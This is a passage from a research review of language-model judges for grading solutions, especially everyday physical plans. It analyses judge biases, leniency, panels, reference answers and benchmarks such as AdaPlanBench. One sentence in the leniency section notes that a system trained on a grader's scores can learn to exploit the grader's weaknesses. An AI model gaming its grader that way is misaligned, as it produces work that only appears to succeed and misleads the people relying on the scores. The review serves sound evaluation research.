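| Effectiveness | 6.0 → 4.1 | 0.17 | 4.8 → 4.8 | 0.02 |
| Overall | 5.4 → 3.4 | −0.09 | 4.6 → 4.0 | 0.16 |

Before they were carried out, the model's ideas were judged better than the human ones, but afterwards they scored lower on every measure. There were so few projects that this final difference could be due to chance, but the scores of the model's ideas also fell further than those of the human ideas, and that difference was statistically significant.

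The correlations matter more for a grader because they show whether the ideas that looked best on paper turned out best. On the whole, they did not. Even for the human ideas, whose average effectiveness hardly changed, the reviewers could barely tell which ones would work.

A strong relationship between the two sets of ratings looks unlikely, but the sample is too small to show that ratings on paper are worthless. With 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. Different reviewers gave the two sets of ratings, which adds noise, and all the ideas were about prompting language models.

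The reviewers' comments suggest that they did so badly because they often assumed a proposed method would work and rated how interesting it would be if it did. They rarely mentioned missing comparisons or heavy computing requirements, which became obvious once someone had done the work. One of the model's ideas relied on a dataset that did not exist.

Automatic predictions may be slightly more accurate. Wen and colleagues tested their trained system on 35 ideas from the same line of research, and it correctly predicted which would work better 63.6% of the time, which is above chance.

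MacGyver's ratings are also judgments of written solutions. A grader that matched them perfectly would reproduce the raters' mistakes, such as approving a plan that sounds workable but fails when someone tries it. Such mistakes are probably less common in MacGyver, because people have far more experience with towels and bottles than with new prompting methods. Carrying out a sample of the solutions would be an inexpensive way to check.

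### Finding fatal flaws before there are results

A grader might manage the easier task of spotting a flaw that would ruin a plan whatever else happened. SoundnessBench tests this ability with machine-learning proposals collected by Ho and colleagues. Typical flaws include a poor choice of comparison, a measure that doesn't fit the question, and test data that leaks into training.

Models caught blatant flaws. GPT-5.4's approval rate for 100 sound proposals fell from 77% to 1% when their experiments were replaced with ones that did not fit the hypothesis. The flaws in real proposals were harder to see, and the 12 models approved most of the unsound ones. A tool that compared proposals with the published literature also approved most of them, passing 66% of the unsound proposals in the subset used to test it, even with a high pass mark.

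The stricter prompt made models reject more proposals, both sound and unsound, but on average it did not make them better at telling the two apart. The average gap between the approval rates for sound and unsound proposals only changed from 18 percentage points to 16. The gap widened from 25 points to 39 for Claude Opus 4.6, but fell from 39 to zero for GPT-5.4, which rejected every proposal under the stricter prompt. Because a prompt can help one model and hurt another, anyone building a grader needs to test each prompt on the model that will use it.

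### Scoring a solution by what it helps to solve

*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes Consequence-Based Utility, a way to grade solutions to research-level mathematics problems without asking a model for a verdict. Nobody may know the answer to such a problem, but the idea is that a correct solution contains a method that should help with similar problems whose answers are known. The "consequences" are the solution's effects on solving those similar problems, not physical results.

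The procedure has four steps:

1. Take the target problem and a candidate solution, which may be right or wrong.
2. Find one or more neighbouring problems that need the same central idea and have known answers.
3. Show a language model the target problem and the candidate solution, then ask it to solve a neighbouring problem. Repeat this many times (64 in the main experiments).
4. Score the candidate by the share of these attempts that reach the known answer.

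In one example, the target problem is to find a number associated with a mathematical structure called D8. A correct solution identifies the right kind of object to count and gets 11,504. A wrong solution begins the same way but counts a different kind of object and gets 170. The neighbouring problem is to find the corresponding number for another structure, E7. A model that copies the wrong solution will probably count the wrong kind of object again, and a program can detect this because the answer for E7 is known.

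Son and colleagues tested the method on 192 problems written by experts, 70 original problems and 122 neighbouring ones. Each original came with ten solutions. An expert wrote one, and language models wrote the other nine, of which four were correct and five wrong. A solution picked at random would be correct half the time.

The researchers compared the method with the same models acting as ordinary judges, which also scored each solution 64 times, giving marks out of ten. "Best pick" below is how often the top-scoring solution was correct. AUC is the chance that a correct solution scores higher than a wrong one, and guessing would give 50%.

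| Model | Best pick, as judge | Best pick, by utility | AUC, as judge | AUC, by utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67% | 76% | 71% | 80% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72% | 75% | 69% | 79% |
| Qwen3-235B | 63% | 73% | 69% | 71% |
| Qwen3-30B | 61% | 76% | 66% | 76% |

Utility did better for every model on both measures, partly because wrong solutions that seemed convincing were less likely to score well on it. Son and colleagues examined 112 wrong solutions that GPT-OSS-120B, acting as a judge, scored above average but that scored below average on utility. About 71% skipped steps that a reader would need, and 31% relied on a named result without explaining it. A polished argument with missing steps can persuade a judge, but it gives a model little help with the next problem.

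The two scores also contain different information. With Qwen3-235B, a simple classifier that used both scores correctly labeled solutions as right or wrong 80% of the time, compared with 73% for utility alone and 67% for the judge's marks alone.

These are open models from 2025, and a stronger model might judge the solutions well enough directly. The advantage of scoring by utility also depends on how difficult the problems are. On an easier set of competition problems, the solution GPT-OSS-20B ranked highest was correct 94% of the time when it judged solutions directly and 86% when they were scored by utility. Reading a solution makes little difference if the model can already solve the neighbouring problem without it.

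### Why this suits mathematics better than physical plans

The method needs neighbouring problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems, where the answer can be a single number. Flattening clay without a roller might be a neighbour of the dough problem, but its answer would be another plan that someone would have to grade.

A bad physical plan can also be a helpful example. The towel answer to the dough problem fails because a rolled towel is too soft, but its general idea of using a cylinder is right. A model that read it might well choose a glass bottle for the clay and succeed, and the towel answer would then get a high score even though it does not work. Physical plans often fail because of one property of one object, which the neighbouring problem may not share, whereas an error in a mathematical method is more likely to carry over to the next problem.

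Everyday problems may also be too easy, since a capable model probably needs no help to think of a bottle.

The method could still work for physical problems with numerical answers, such as how much powder to dissolve in a liquid to make an object float. A solution that used the wrong relation between mass and density would give wrong amounts for other liquids, and a program could check those amounts by calculation. Son and colleagues suggest extending their method to other sciences, but tested it only on mathematics.

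## In what ways are language-model judges unreliable?

A judge can wrongly approve the towel answer to the dough problem for three reasons. Its verdicts may be partly random, so that the same model rejects the same answer on the next try. It may be biased, so that something irrelevant, such as the answer's length, shifts its verdicts in one direction. Or it may not know that a rolled towel is too soft. Asking again reveals only the randomness, because bias and missing knowledge can produce the same wrong verdict every time.

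### The June 2026 audit

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports the broadest measurements, with about 541,000 judgments collected over 118 runs. The researchers tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of chat answers labelled with expert preferences, JudgeBench has 350 items labelled for objective correctness, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a better and a worse answer. The researchers switched off extended reasoning in the models that have it, and set to zero the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words.

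On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points below its raw agreement with people. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. The average gap was 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

Chance agreement, which kappa subtracts, can explain only part of the gap, though Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. They put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, so 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. Ties probably account for much of the rest. The percentages leave out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them, so picking a winner for those pairs would lower a judge's kappa.

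The ranking of the judges also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. The paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but its table of kappas shows 15. Small differences in kappa can move a judge many places on MT-Bench, where all 21 kappas lie between 0.38 and 0.51. On JudgeBench they range from 0.27 to 0.88. Feasibility is closer to correctness, which JudgeBench measures, than to preference, so a benchmark like JudgeBench deserves more weight when choosing a judge for physical plans.

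Two judges gave nearly the same verdicts on repeated runs but were strongly biased by the order of the answers. Their test-retest reliability, where 1 means identical verdicts, was 0.992 for Qwen 3 8B and 0.988 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each pair of answers appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick the first answer half the time. The first answer's share of wins differed from half by 19 percentage points for Qwen and 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with less than 5 for 12 of the 21 judges.

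*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, September 2026) found a similar problem with scores. Two small, locally run models gave each of 300 answers a mark out of 100, three times. Llama 3 8B gave the same mark all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. But their marks correlated at only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average marks of nine people, who agreed closely with one another. Llama was more consistent but less accurate, with marks that were 23 points too high on average, while Qwen's were about 10 points too high. Larger models would probably match people better, but consistent marks wouldn't be evidence that they do.

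Judges are less consistent at higher temperatures. Norman and colleagues cite earlier tests in which judges repeated over 95% of their verdicts at a temperature of 0, but as few as 70% at a temperature of 1.

### Position

A judge comparing two answers may favour one because of its position in the prompt. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) suggests this may happen because attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text as it writes, tends to favour the beginning of a prompt. In its tests, four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and could not declare a tie. The judges contradicted themselves, choosing the same position both times, on 24% (GPT-OSS-120B) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of pairs.

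Attention to early text can't explain every case, because some judges favour the second answer. *BayesJudge* (2026) lists 908 pairs of summaries on which the order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict. The model chose whichever summary came second on 794 of them, and whichever came first on only one. Yet the same model's position bias was only 4 points in Norman and colleagues' audit, which used chat answers, so a bias measured on one task doesn't reliably predict the bias on another.

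The order of two answers affects a language-model judge's verdict most when the answers are close in quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). Order also seems to matter more on harder comparisons. When Norman and colleagues reversed the order, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of the harder JudgeBench pairs.

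Order can also affect judges that score one solution at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats rubric scoring as a multiple-choice question whose options are the possible scores. Across six judges and four datasets, the order of the options and the order of the criteria both affected which score the judges chose. A feasibility grader might therefore reject more plans, or fewer, if its prompt listed "infeasible" first.

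### Length

Longer answers are often more thorough, so a model may come to treat length as a sign of quality and favour long answers even when the extra words add nothing. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which language-model judges favoured longer answers more than people did. Norman and colleagues found almost no such preference. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011.

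Their result is encouraging, but it comes from one prompt and one benchmark. A correlation can also miss a bias if the longer answers in the sample happen to be worse in other ways. Adding useless text to an answer is a more direct test. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tried this on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs designed to mislead judges. They measured a length bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and about 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models. Length bias is probably much weaker in better judges but still present.

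A grader may favour long plans, or it may penalise them because it requires every claim to pass. Padding a few plans with harmless detail would show which it does.

### A model's own outputs

Some judges favour their own answers. One explanation, which *Who Judges Matters* (2026) traces through earlier research, is that judges tend to give higher scores to text they can easily predict, and a model can easily predict text in its own style.

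Judges' bias toward their own answers is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may really be the best ones. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates bias from quality by comparing the scores a judge gives its own answers with independent judgments of the same answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) instead adjusts for quality statistically. After that adjustment, the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. On one dataset in *UDA* (2025), some judges overrated their own answers by as much as 90% relative to other judges, and others underrated theirs by up to 38%.

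Judges can also favour the output of related models. *Preference Leakage* (2025) tested judges on answers from models trained on another model's text. Its measure of favouritism averaged 23.6% when the judge had written that text, 8.9% when a model from the same series had, and 2.8% when a model from a different series had. This is a reason for caution about using a GPT model to grade MacGyver solutions, because GPT-4 wrote the problems and drafted the approved answers.

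Judges sometimes favour human-written text over text written by AI. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark short physics essays. Human markers gave the AI-written and student-written essays almost the same average mark, but the models generally gave the AI-written ones lower marks.

### Leniency

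Judges are often much better at accepting good answers than at rejecting bad ones. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) asked 14 models to judge feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by school students. Most judges accepted over 96% of valid feedback and rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of valid feedback.

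Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would be right about 92.5% of the time. A judge that accepted 96% of the valid items and rejected 25% of the invalid ones would be right about 91% of the time.

A language-model judge can accept a wrong answer because it looks like a right one. Yeadon and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mark GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions. Without a reference solution, all five gave full marks to 13 answers that human markers had given zero. One of those questions asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. The answer had sensible units and a plausible value, but it included only the weight of the water and left out the pressure of the air above it, which contributes nearly six times as much.

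Judges also tend to overlook missing steps. *OSReward* (2026) tests judges of AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer, such as changing a setting. About two thirds of all the judges' errors were accepting an incomplete task as a success, and this was every judge's most common error. The same judges could easily accept a household plan that stops one step short of the goal. Leniency does more harm when the grader's scores guide training, because the system being trained can learn the grader's weaknesses.

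### Prompt, scale and choice of model

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) studied how much a judge's design affects its verdicts. In their main test, 60 judge designs graded Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 difficult questions against verified correct answers. The designs combined ten models, three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort.

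The judges' accuracy averaged 96.5% and ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%, but the kind of error they made varied widely. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are wrong acceptances. Leniency was 81.3% with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest, and reasoning effort had almost no effect on it. It varied most between models, from 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Gemini 3.7 Flash was judging answers from a related model, which may have contributed to its leniency.

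The drop in leniency sounds like a large improvement, but most of it came from new mistakes in the other direction. The published error counts work out as follows, with 12,000 verdicts for each prompt:

| Prompt | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 330 | about 76 | 406 |
| Longest | about 249 | about 226 | 475 |

The longest prompt therefore prevented about 80 wrong acceptances but added about 150 wrong rejections, probably because detailed instructions give a judge more grounds for finding fault, whether or not there is one. The prompt could still be worth using to grade safety-critical plans, where a wrong acceptance does more harm than a wrong rejection.

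The high accuracy also needs qualification, because the judges were given the correct answer and their own overwhelming majority determined the label for 553 of the 600 items. A mistake that nearly all of them shared would therefore count as correct. On the other 47 items, which the researchers settled by hand, accuracy averaged only 64%, and changing the model reversed 36.5% of the verdicts.

The choice of rating scale matters because numbers have meanings of their own. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the models rate the toxicity of sentences on four scales, then converted all the ratings to a 1-to-7 scale. Changing only the scale moved a judge's average rating by up to 0.93 points. Most of the differences came from the scale running from −3 to 3, probably because zero suggests "neutral", whereas the researchers meant it as a middling amount of toxicity. SFBench's feasibility scale is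 also centred on zero, but there zero does mean that the evidence favours neither side.

### What the usual remedies leave in place

| Remedy | What it can reduce | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order | Preference for a position | Other biases and missing knowledge |
| Repeating one judge | Random variation | Bias and missing knowledge |
| A panel of different models | Random variation, and biases that pull in different directions | Errors that the models share |
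| A reference answer | Missing knowledge, and acceptance of plausible wrong answers | Rejection of valid alternatives, and errors in the reference |

The usual way to control for position bias is to ask for each comparison twice, with the answers swapped, and count a win only if both verdicts agree. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that the two verdicts conflicted for 25% of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% with Llama 3 8B. Even MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges in Yang and colleagues' study, changed 14.7% of its verdicts. Swapping stops these conflicts from favouring either answer, but it doubles the number of judgements. It also doesn't correct errors that are unrelated to position, such as a preference for long answers or a failure to account for a towel being soft. For a judge that scores solutions one at a time, the equivalent is to vary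 the order of the possible scores.

Running the same judge several times helps only if its errors differ from one run to the next. Yang and colleagues took the majority vote of one, three and five runs of Qwen3-1.7B on LLMBar, and its accuracy was 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2%, respectively. That is a weak test, since voting can't be expected to correct the errors of a judge that is wrong more often than right. The correlation between a judge's errors on different runs is more informative. It was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges, where 0 would mean that the errors were unrelated.

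A standard formula shows how little such votes add. If *k* votes have an average error correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as this number of independent votes:

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With a correlation of 0.7, five runs are worth about 1.3 independent votes.

**Panels of different models.** Models from different companies make more varied errors, but they still make many of the same ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine judges from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

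The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. This comparison slightly favors the best member, because nobody knows in advance which judge will be best. People also disagreed about many of the items, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result on a different task, where ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Varying the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training did not eliminate the shared errors.

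Panels work better against biases that differ between models. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's rating tasks, averaging three judges based on different models reduced the average bias by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment, because some models rated too high and others too low. Averaging can't correct a misconception about physics that all the judges share. All five models gave the swimming pool full marks, so the average was full marks too.

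Majority voting doesn't fix leniency either. Jain and colleagues' 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback by majority vote. Rejecting an item whenever at least four judges voted against it raised this to 30.9%, while the panel still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. This veto is a simple improvement, but the panel still accepted more than two thirds of the invalid feedback, and finding the best number of votes required human labels.

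**Reference answers.** A reference answer can supply knowledge that the judge lacks or fails to use. When Yeadon and colleagues gave five models the correct solutions, the number of worthless answers that all five gave full marks fell from 13 to 2. But the number of fully correct answers that all five gave zero rose from 9 to 12. One of these was 9.361 yards where the expected answer was 9.4, which the models also rejected without the solution. A reference can make a judge stricter about such details, and the risk is greater for everyday plans, which have many acceptable answers.

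The reference solution also has to be correct. When Yeadon and colleagues gave the models false solutions, made for example by changing a sign or multiplying a number by ten, the models' averaged marks were off by 32% of the available marks, compared with 13% with no solution and 8% with the correct one.

Older judges sometimes had the opposite fault and ignored the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with wrong ones and told judges to grade by the reference anyway. On science questions, GPT-4o followed the instruction in 49.8% of its verdicts, down from 98.5% with the original references. GPT-5's figure fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Newer judges therefore seem more likely to follow a reference even when it is wrong.

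For physical plans, adding relevant facts to the problem, such as that a rolled towel compresses, may be safer than giving the judge a model answer. A model answer that uses the wine bottle could suggest that it is the only solution.

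## How closely have graders matched people on everyday physical plans?

Graders have come close to human judgments of everyday plans on concrete questions, such as whether a plan uses a forbidden object. They have matched people less well on whether a plan is physically plausible and would work. These results are hard to interpret because people barely agreed with one another in one study, and only one person rated each plan in another.

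The evidence comes from four graders built for MacGyver problems. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) scores household plans on eight qualities. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* has three copies of a model discuss each solution before giving a verdict. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* use simpler prompts to get a score from a model. All four graders judge the solution as a whole instead of splitting it into claims and checking each one, as Tian and colleagues proposed, so their results can't show how well that method would work.

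| Study | Output | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Eight scores from 1 to 5, and a list of broken restrictions | 240 plans, one annotator each |
| *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* | Yes or no for feasibility, safety and effectiveness | 50 solutions, five annotators each |
| Padmakumar and colleagues | One quality score from 1 to 5 | Correlation of 0.62 |
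| *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* | Scores from 1 to 5 for feasibility and efficiency | None in the main text |

### How AdaPlanBench grades a plan

AdaPlanBench has 307 household tasks adapted from MacGyver, such as opening a tight pickle jar. Liu and colleagues removed the original lists of available tools, so the planning model can start by assuming an ordinary home. Each task has hidden restrictions, and a simulated user reveals them only when a plan breaks them. The model then revises its plan.

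To create the restrictions, a language model extracts the tools from sample plans. If a plan for removing creases from a suit uses an iron, one restriction might be that there is no iron at home, and another that the user worries about high-heat tools. Extracting tools resembles extracting claims, but it happens only while the researchers build the tasks. The judges that grade a new plan receive the whole plan at once.

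GPT-5.4 checks the plan against the list of missing objects and, separately, against the list of user preferences. It reports any missing object the plan uses and any preference the plan violates. Three other models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.6-Flash, each score the plan from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The plan passes only if their average score for each quality is at least 4.

Liu and colleagues use "feasibility" to mean only whether the tools are common in a home. Physical plausibility is whether the tools would have the claimed effects, and effectiveness is whether the plan would accomplish the task. In the scoring guide's example of water spilled on a kitchen floor, shining a flashlight on the water until it evaporates gets 1 for physical plausibility, and surrounding the water with paper towels and leaving them there gets 1 for effectiveness.

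The judges caught some serious faults. GPT-5 proposed juicing an orange by freezing the segments and letting them thaw on chopsticks over a glass. Most of the juice would stay in the fruit, and the plan scored 2.00 for physical plausibility. Asked to fix a lamp with damaged wiring, GPT-5 proposed covering the plug, labelling it and putting the lamp away in a box. That is safe but leaves the lamp broken, and the plan scored 1.33 for effectiveness. Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed unclogging a toilet by flushing ice cubes down it to ram the clog. Ice floats, and the plan scored 1.33 for physical plausibility. Liu and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate the planners' errors, so the cases don't show how often the judges miss such faults.

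### The AdaPlanBench human study

Eight PhD-level annotators each rated 30 final plans, one from each of ten models for each of three tasks, on the same eight scales the judges used. On six of the eight qualities, the annotator's score exactly matched the judges' average for at least 60% of the plans. The exceptions were physical plausibility and effectiveness, which matter most for whether a plan would work. Across all eight qualities, more than 80% of the annotators' scores were within one point of the judges' average.

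The table shows the judges' average scores in the benchmark's main test, over all ten planning models.

| Quality | Average score | Exact agreement for at least 60% of plans |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (no outside help) | 4.98 | Yes |
| Concreteness | 4.77 | Yes |
| Order of steps | 4.75 | Yes |
| Tool availability | 4.69 | Yes |
| Safety | 4.56 | Yes |
| Physical plausibility | 4.08 | No |
| Awareness of consequences | 3.88 | Yes |
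| Effectiveness | 3.72 | No |

High average scores make agreement by chance more likely. Agreement on autonomy, where nearly every plan gets a 5, is therefore weak evidence that the judges grade well. High averages don't fully explain the agreement, since awareness of consequences also had a low average but still reached 60%.

Exact agreement can also be too strict a test. Three judges' scores often average 4.33 or 4.67, which an annotator can't match because annotators can give only whole numbers.

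But a one-point difference in scores can greatly change the success rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 34.5% of the tasks with a pass mark of 4, and would have succeeded on 68.7% with a pass mark of 3. Lowering the pass mark by one point has about the same effect as using judges who are one point more generous. Most of the model's failures came from the judges' scores, since its final plan broke no restrictions on 91% of the tasks.

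The study can't provide a human ceiling, meaning how closely two people would agree, because only one person rated each plan. If an annotator gives a plan 3 for effectiveness and the judges average 4, the judges may be too generous or the annotator may be unusually strict. Telling which would require other people's ratings of the same plan. Comparing the annotators' average scores wouldn't show who was strict, because each annotator rated different tasks. Judges that matched the annotator's effectiveness score on half of the plans would be doing as well as another person if two people would also agree on only half, but badly if two people would agree on 90%.

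Liu and colleagues also report that the three judges were consistent, with an average standard deviation below 0.30 for every quality. But their formula, as written, compares the judges' average scores for each planning model, not their scores for each plan. Suppose one judge gives 5 to half of a model's plans and 3 to the other half, and a second judge does the reverse. They disagree about every plan, but both average 4, so the standard deviation between them is zero.

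The judges did better on the narrower question of whether a plan broke a restriction. On 166 plans, GPT-5.4 listed exactly the same broken restrictions as the majority of human annotators about 90% of the time, and was off by more than one on only five. This is probably because the question mostly takes careful reading. Noticing that a plan uses a butter knife is easier than working out how much juice drips from a thawing orange.

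### A judge made of three analysts

The judge in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* uses three copies of GPT-4o to assess feasibility, safety and effectiveness separately. For each criterion, one copy analyses the problem and its constraints, another analyses the solution and the objects it uses, and the third analyses what it would take to meet the criterion. They save their observations in a database and look up the most relevant ones as they answer each other's questions. After one or two rounds, the most confident copy gives a yes-or-no verdict.

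Looking up selected observations uses fewer tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) than rereading the whole discussion. Grading one solution takes about 27,500 tokens, 63% fewer than with ChatEval, an earlier judge that also uses discussion.

This design is closer to Tian and colleagues' proposal than the other three are. The analysts are prompted to work out any missing property that affects the verdict, such as the likely height of a ladder. Asking how firm the rolled towel is would similarly expose the flaw in that answer to the dough problem. But the observations are the analysts' own comments, and no separate step extracts the solution's claims or tests them one at a time.

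To test the judge, five student volunteers assessed 50 solutions written by GPT-4o and two weaker models. Each student gave 150 verdicts, one for each of three criteria per solution, and the majority vote became the answer key. The published percentages correspond to the counts below. The fixed answer was added here for comparison and is based on the share of solutions that the majority said met each criterion.

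| Judge | Verdicts matching the majority | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three analysts, using GPT-4o-mini | 83 of 150 | 55% |
| GPT-4o alone, four prompts | 97 to 101 | 65% to 67% |
| Always "feasible, safe, not effective" | 110 | 73% |
| ChatEval | 115 | 77% |
| Individual students | 120 to 127 | 80% to 85% |
| Three analysts, using GPT-4o | 127 | 85% |

The fixed answer does well because the majority called 52% of the solutions feasible, 90% safe and only 22% effective. It beats GPT-4o with each of the four ordinary prompts, even though it requires no reading. The three-analyst judge beats it by only 17 verdicts, so the judge's 85% is much less impressive than it looks.

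Even if all 150 verdicts were independent, the 85% would also have a margin of error of about six points either way. The researchers tried seven settings for how confident the analysts must be to stop early and kept the most accurate one. If they chose it using the same 50 solutions, the 85% is probably slightly too high.

### Matching people who disagree

The researchers describe the judge's accuracy as comparable to that of individual annotators, and it did match the majority as often as the best student did. But the students agreed little with one another. Their pairwise kappas ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 and averaged 0.23, compared with 0.71 for the people who rated answers in the original MacGyver study.

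Students who agree so little can still match the majority about 80% of the time, partly because each student's own vote counts towards it. If all five students decided feasibility by tossing a coin, each would match the majority whenever at least two of the other four agreed with them, which has a probability of 11/16, or 69%. An outside judge tossing a coin would match it 50% of the time.

The same calculation works for all three criteria. The written instructions told the students to expect about 50% of solutions to be feasible, 80% to 90% to be safe and 30% to 40% to be effective. If five people voted yes at random at those rates, using the midpoints of the ranges, each would agree with the group's majority about 75% of the time on average. The students averaged 82%, so much of their apparent accuracy comes from the way the researchers calculated it.

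This makes the judge's 85% look better in one respect, because the judge's own vote did not count toward the majority. A random outsider using the same midpoints would have matched the random majority only about 64% of the time.

The answer key itself is the larger problem. If kappa is treated as a correlation, which is only approximately right, a standard formula estimates how closely the combined votes of two separate panels would agree. For panels of five students with an average kappa of 0.23, the estimate is:

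(5 × 0.23) ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.23) ≈ 0.60

A second panel could therefore produce a noticeably different answer key. Raising the figure to 0.9 would take about 30 students per solution. The judge's 85% shows that it predicts this panel's majority fairly well, but is much weaker evidence that it can identify which plans would work.

The students may have agreed about most solutions despite the low kappas. The published values appear to average the three criteria, and the same kappa corresponds to a different rate of agreement for each, depending on how many solutions pass. If two students each call 90% of solutions safe, a kappa of 0.22 means they agree on 86%. For feasibility, where about half the solutions pass, it means they agree on 61%.

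The instructions may have contributed to the disagreement. They defined a feasible solution as one that the average person could carry out, but also told the students to imagine a well-trained person who takes precautions. A plan that needs a steady hand could pass or fail depending on which person the student had in mind. However, telling the students what percentages to expect should have reduced disagreement by discouraging them from being unusually strict or lenient.

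The original MacGyver raters had a simpler task in one way, because they made a single overall judgment of each answer. They were also paid and had to qualify for the work. It's unclear how much each difference matters, since the two studies used different solutions and rating scales.

### Two simpler feasibility prompts

Padmakumar and colleagues used GPT-4o to score solutions from 1 to 5, with a prompt they describe as checking whether a solution "correctly utilizes the provided tools in a valid manner" and resolves the problem. The scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.62 with human ratings, so they account for only about 38% of the variation in those ratings. Tian and colleagues found a much lower correlation, 0.12, between BERTScore and their own set of ratings.

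A correlation also depends on how much the solutions vary in quality. Padmakumar and colleagues studied small open models, whose MacGyver solutions had average quality scores from 0.28 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. The dataset's approved answers averaged 0.91. If the human comparison included many of the worst solutions, GPT-4o could have correlated well with people by recognising obvious failures, even if it couldn't tell a nearly workable plan from a workable one.

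The prompt in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* is more specific. It asks, "does the proposed solution actually work given the available tools?", and tells the judge to ignore efficiency, which has its own prompt. The judge also sees whether the problem is solvable. The scale is roughly as follows:

- 5 for a fully feasible solution, or a correct explanation of why the problem is unsolvable
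- 4 for a mostly feasible solution with minor gaps
- 3 for a clear flaw that someone could still patch
- 2 for a solution that "would not work as written"
- 1 for a mistake about whether the problem is solvable

Giving the judge the solvability label prevents it from accepting a confident plan for an impossible problem. But the scale combines the ability to recognise whether a problem can be solved with the ability to produce a plan that works. The line between 2 and 3 is also vague. The towel answer to the dough problem wouldn't work as written, but replacing the towel with the wine bottle could fix it, so either score seems reasonable.

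The main text of the study doesn't compare these feasibility scores with human ratings. It's also unclear which model produced them, since the main text names Claude Opus 4.7 but a note beside the prompt names Gemini 2.5 Flash. This matters because one model can grade much more leniently than another.

Small differences in the scores are hard to interpret without a human check. The study trained three models on a word game and counted higher MacGyver scores as gains in creativity. The largest model's average feasibility score rose from 2.933 to 2.941. If scores typically vary by about one point from problem to problem, chance could easily produce a change that small over 1,683 problems. The smallest model's gain, from 2.86 to 2.97, is less likely to be chance, but it could still reflect better guesses about solvability instead of better plans.

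### Four meanings of "feasible"

These studies use the word "feasible" for different things, so their scores aren't comparable. The towel answer shows how far apart the definitions are:

| Definition | Likely verdict on the towel answer |
|---|---|
| AdaPlanBench: the tools are common in a home | Feasible, since most homes have a towel |
| Three-analyst study: an average person could carry it out with the materials used | Feasible, but not effective |
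| Word-game study: the solution works with the available tools | Score of 2 or 3 out of 5 |
| Original MacGyver study: every step is achievable and the approach solves the problem | Infeasible |

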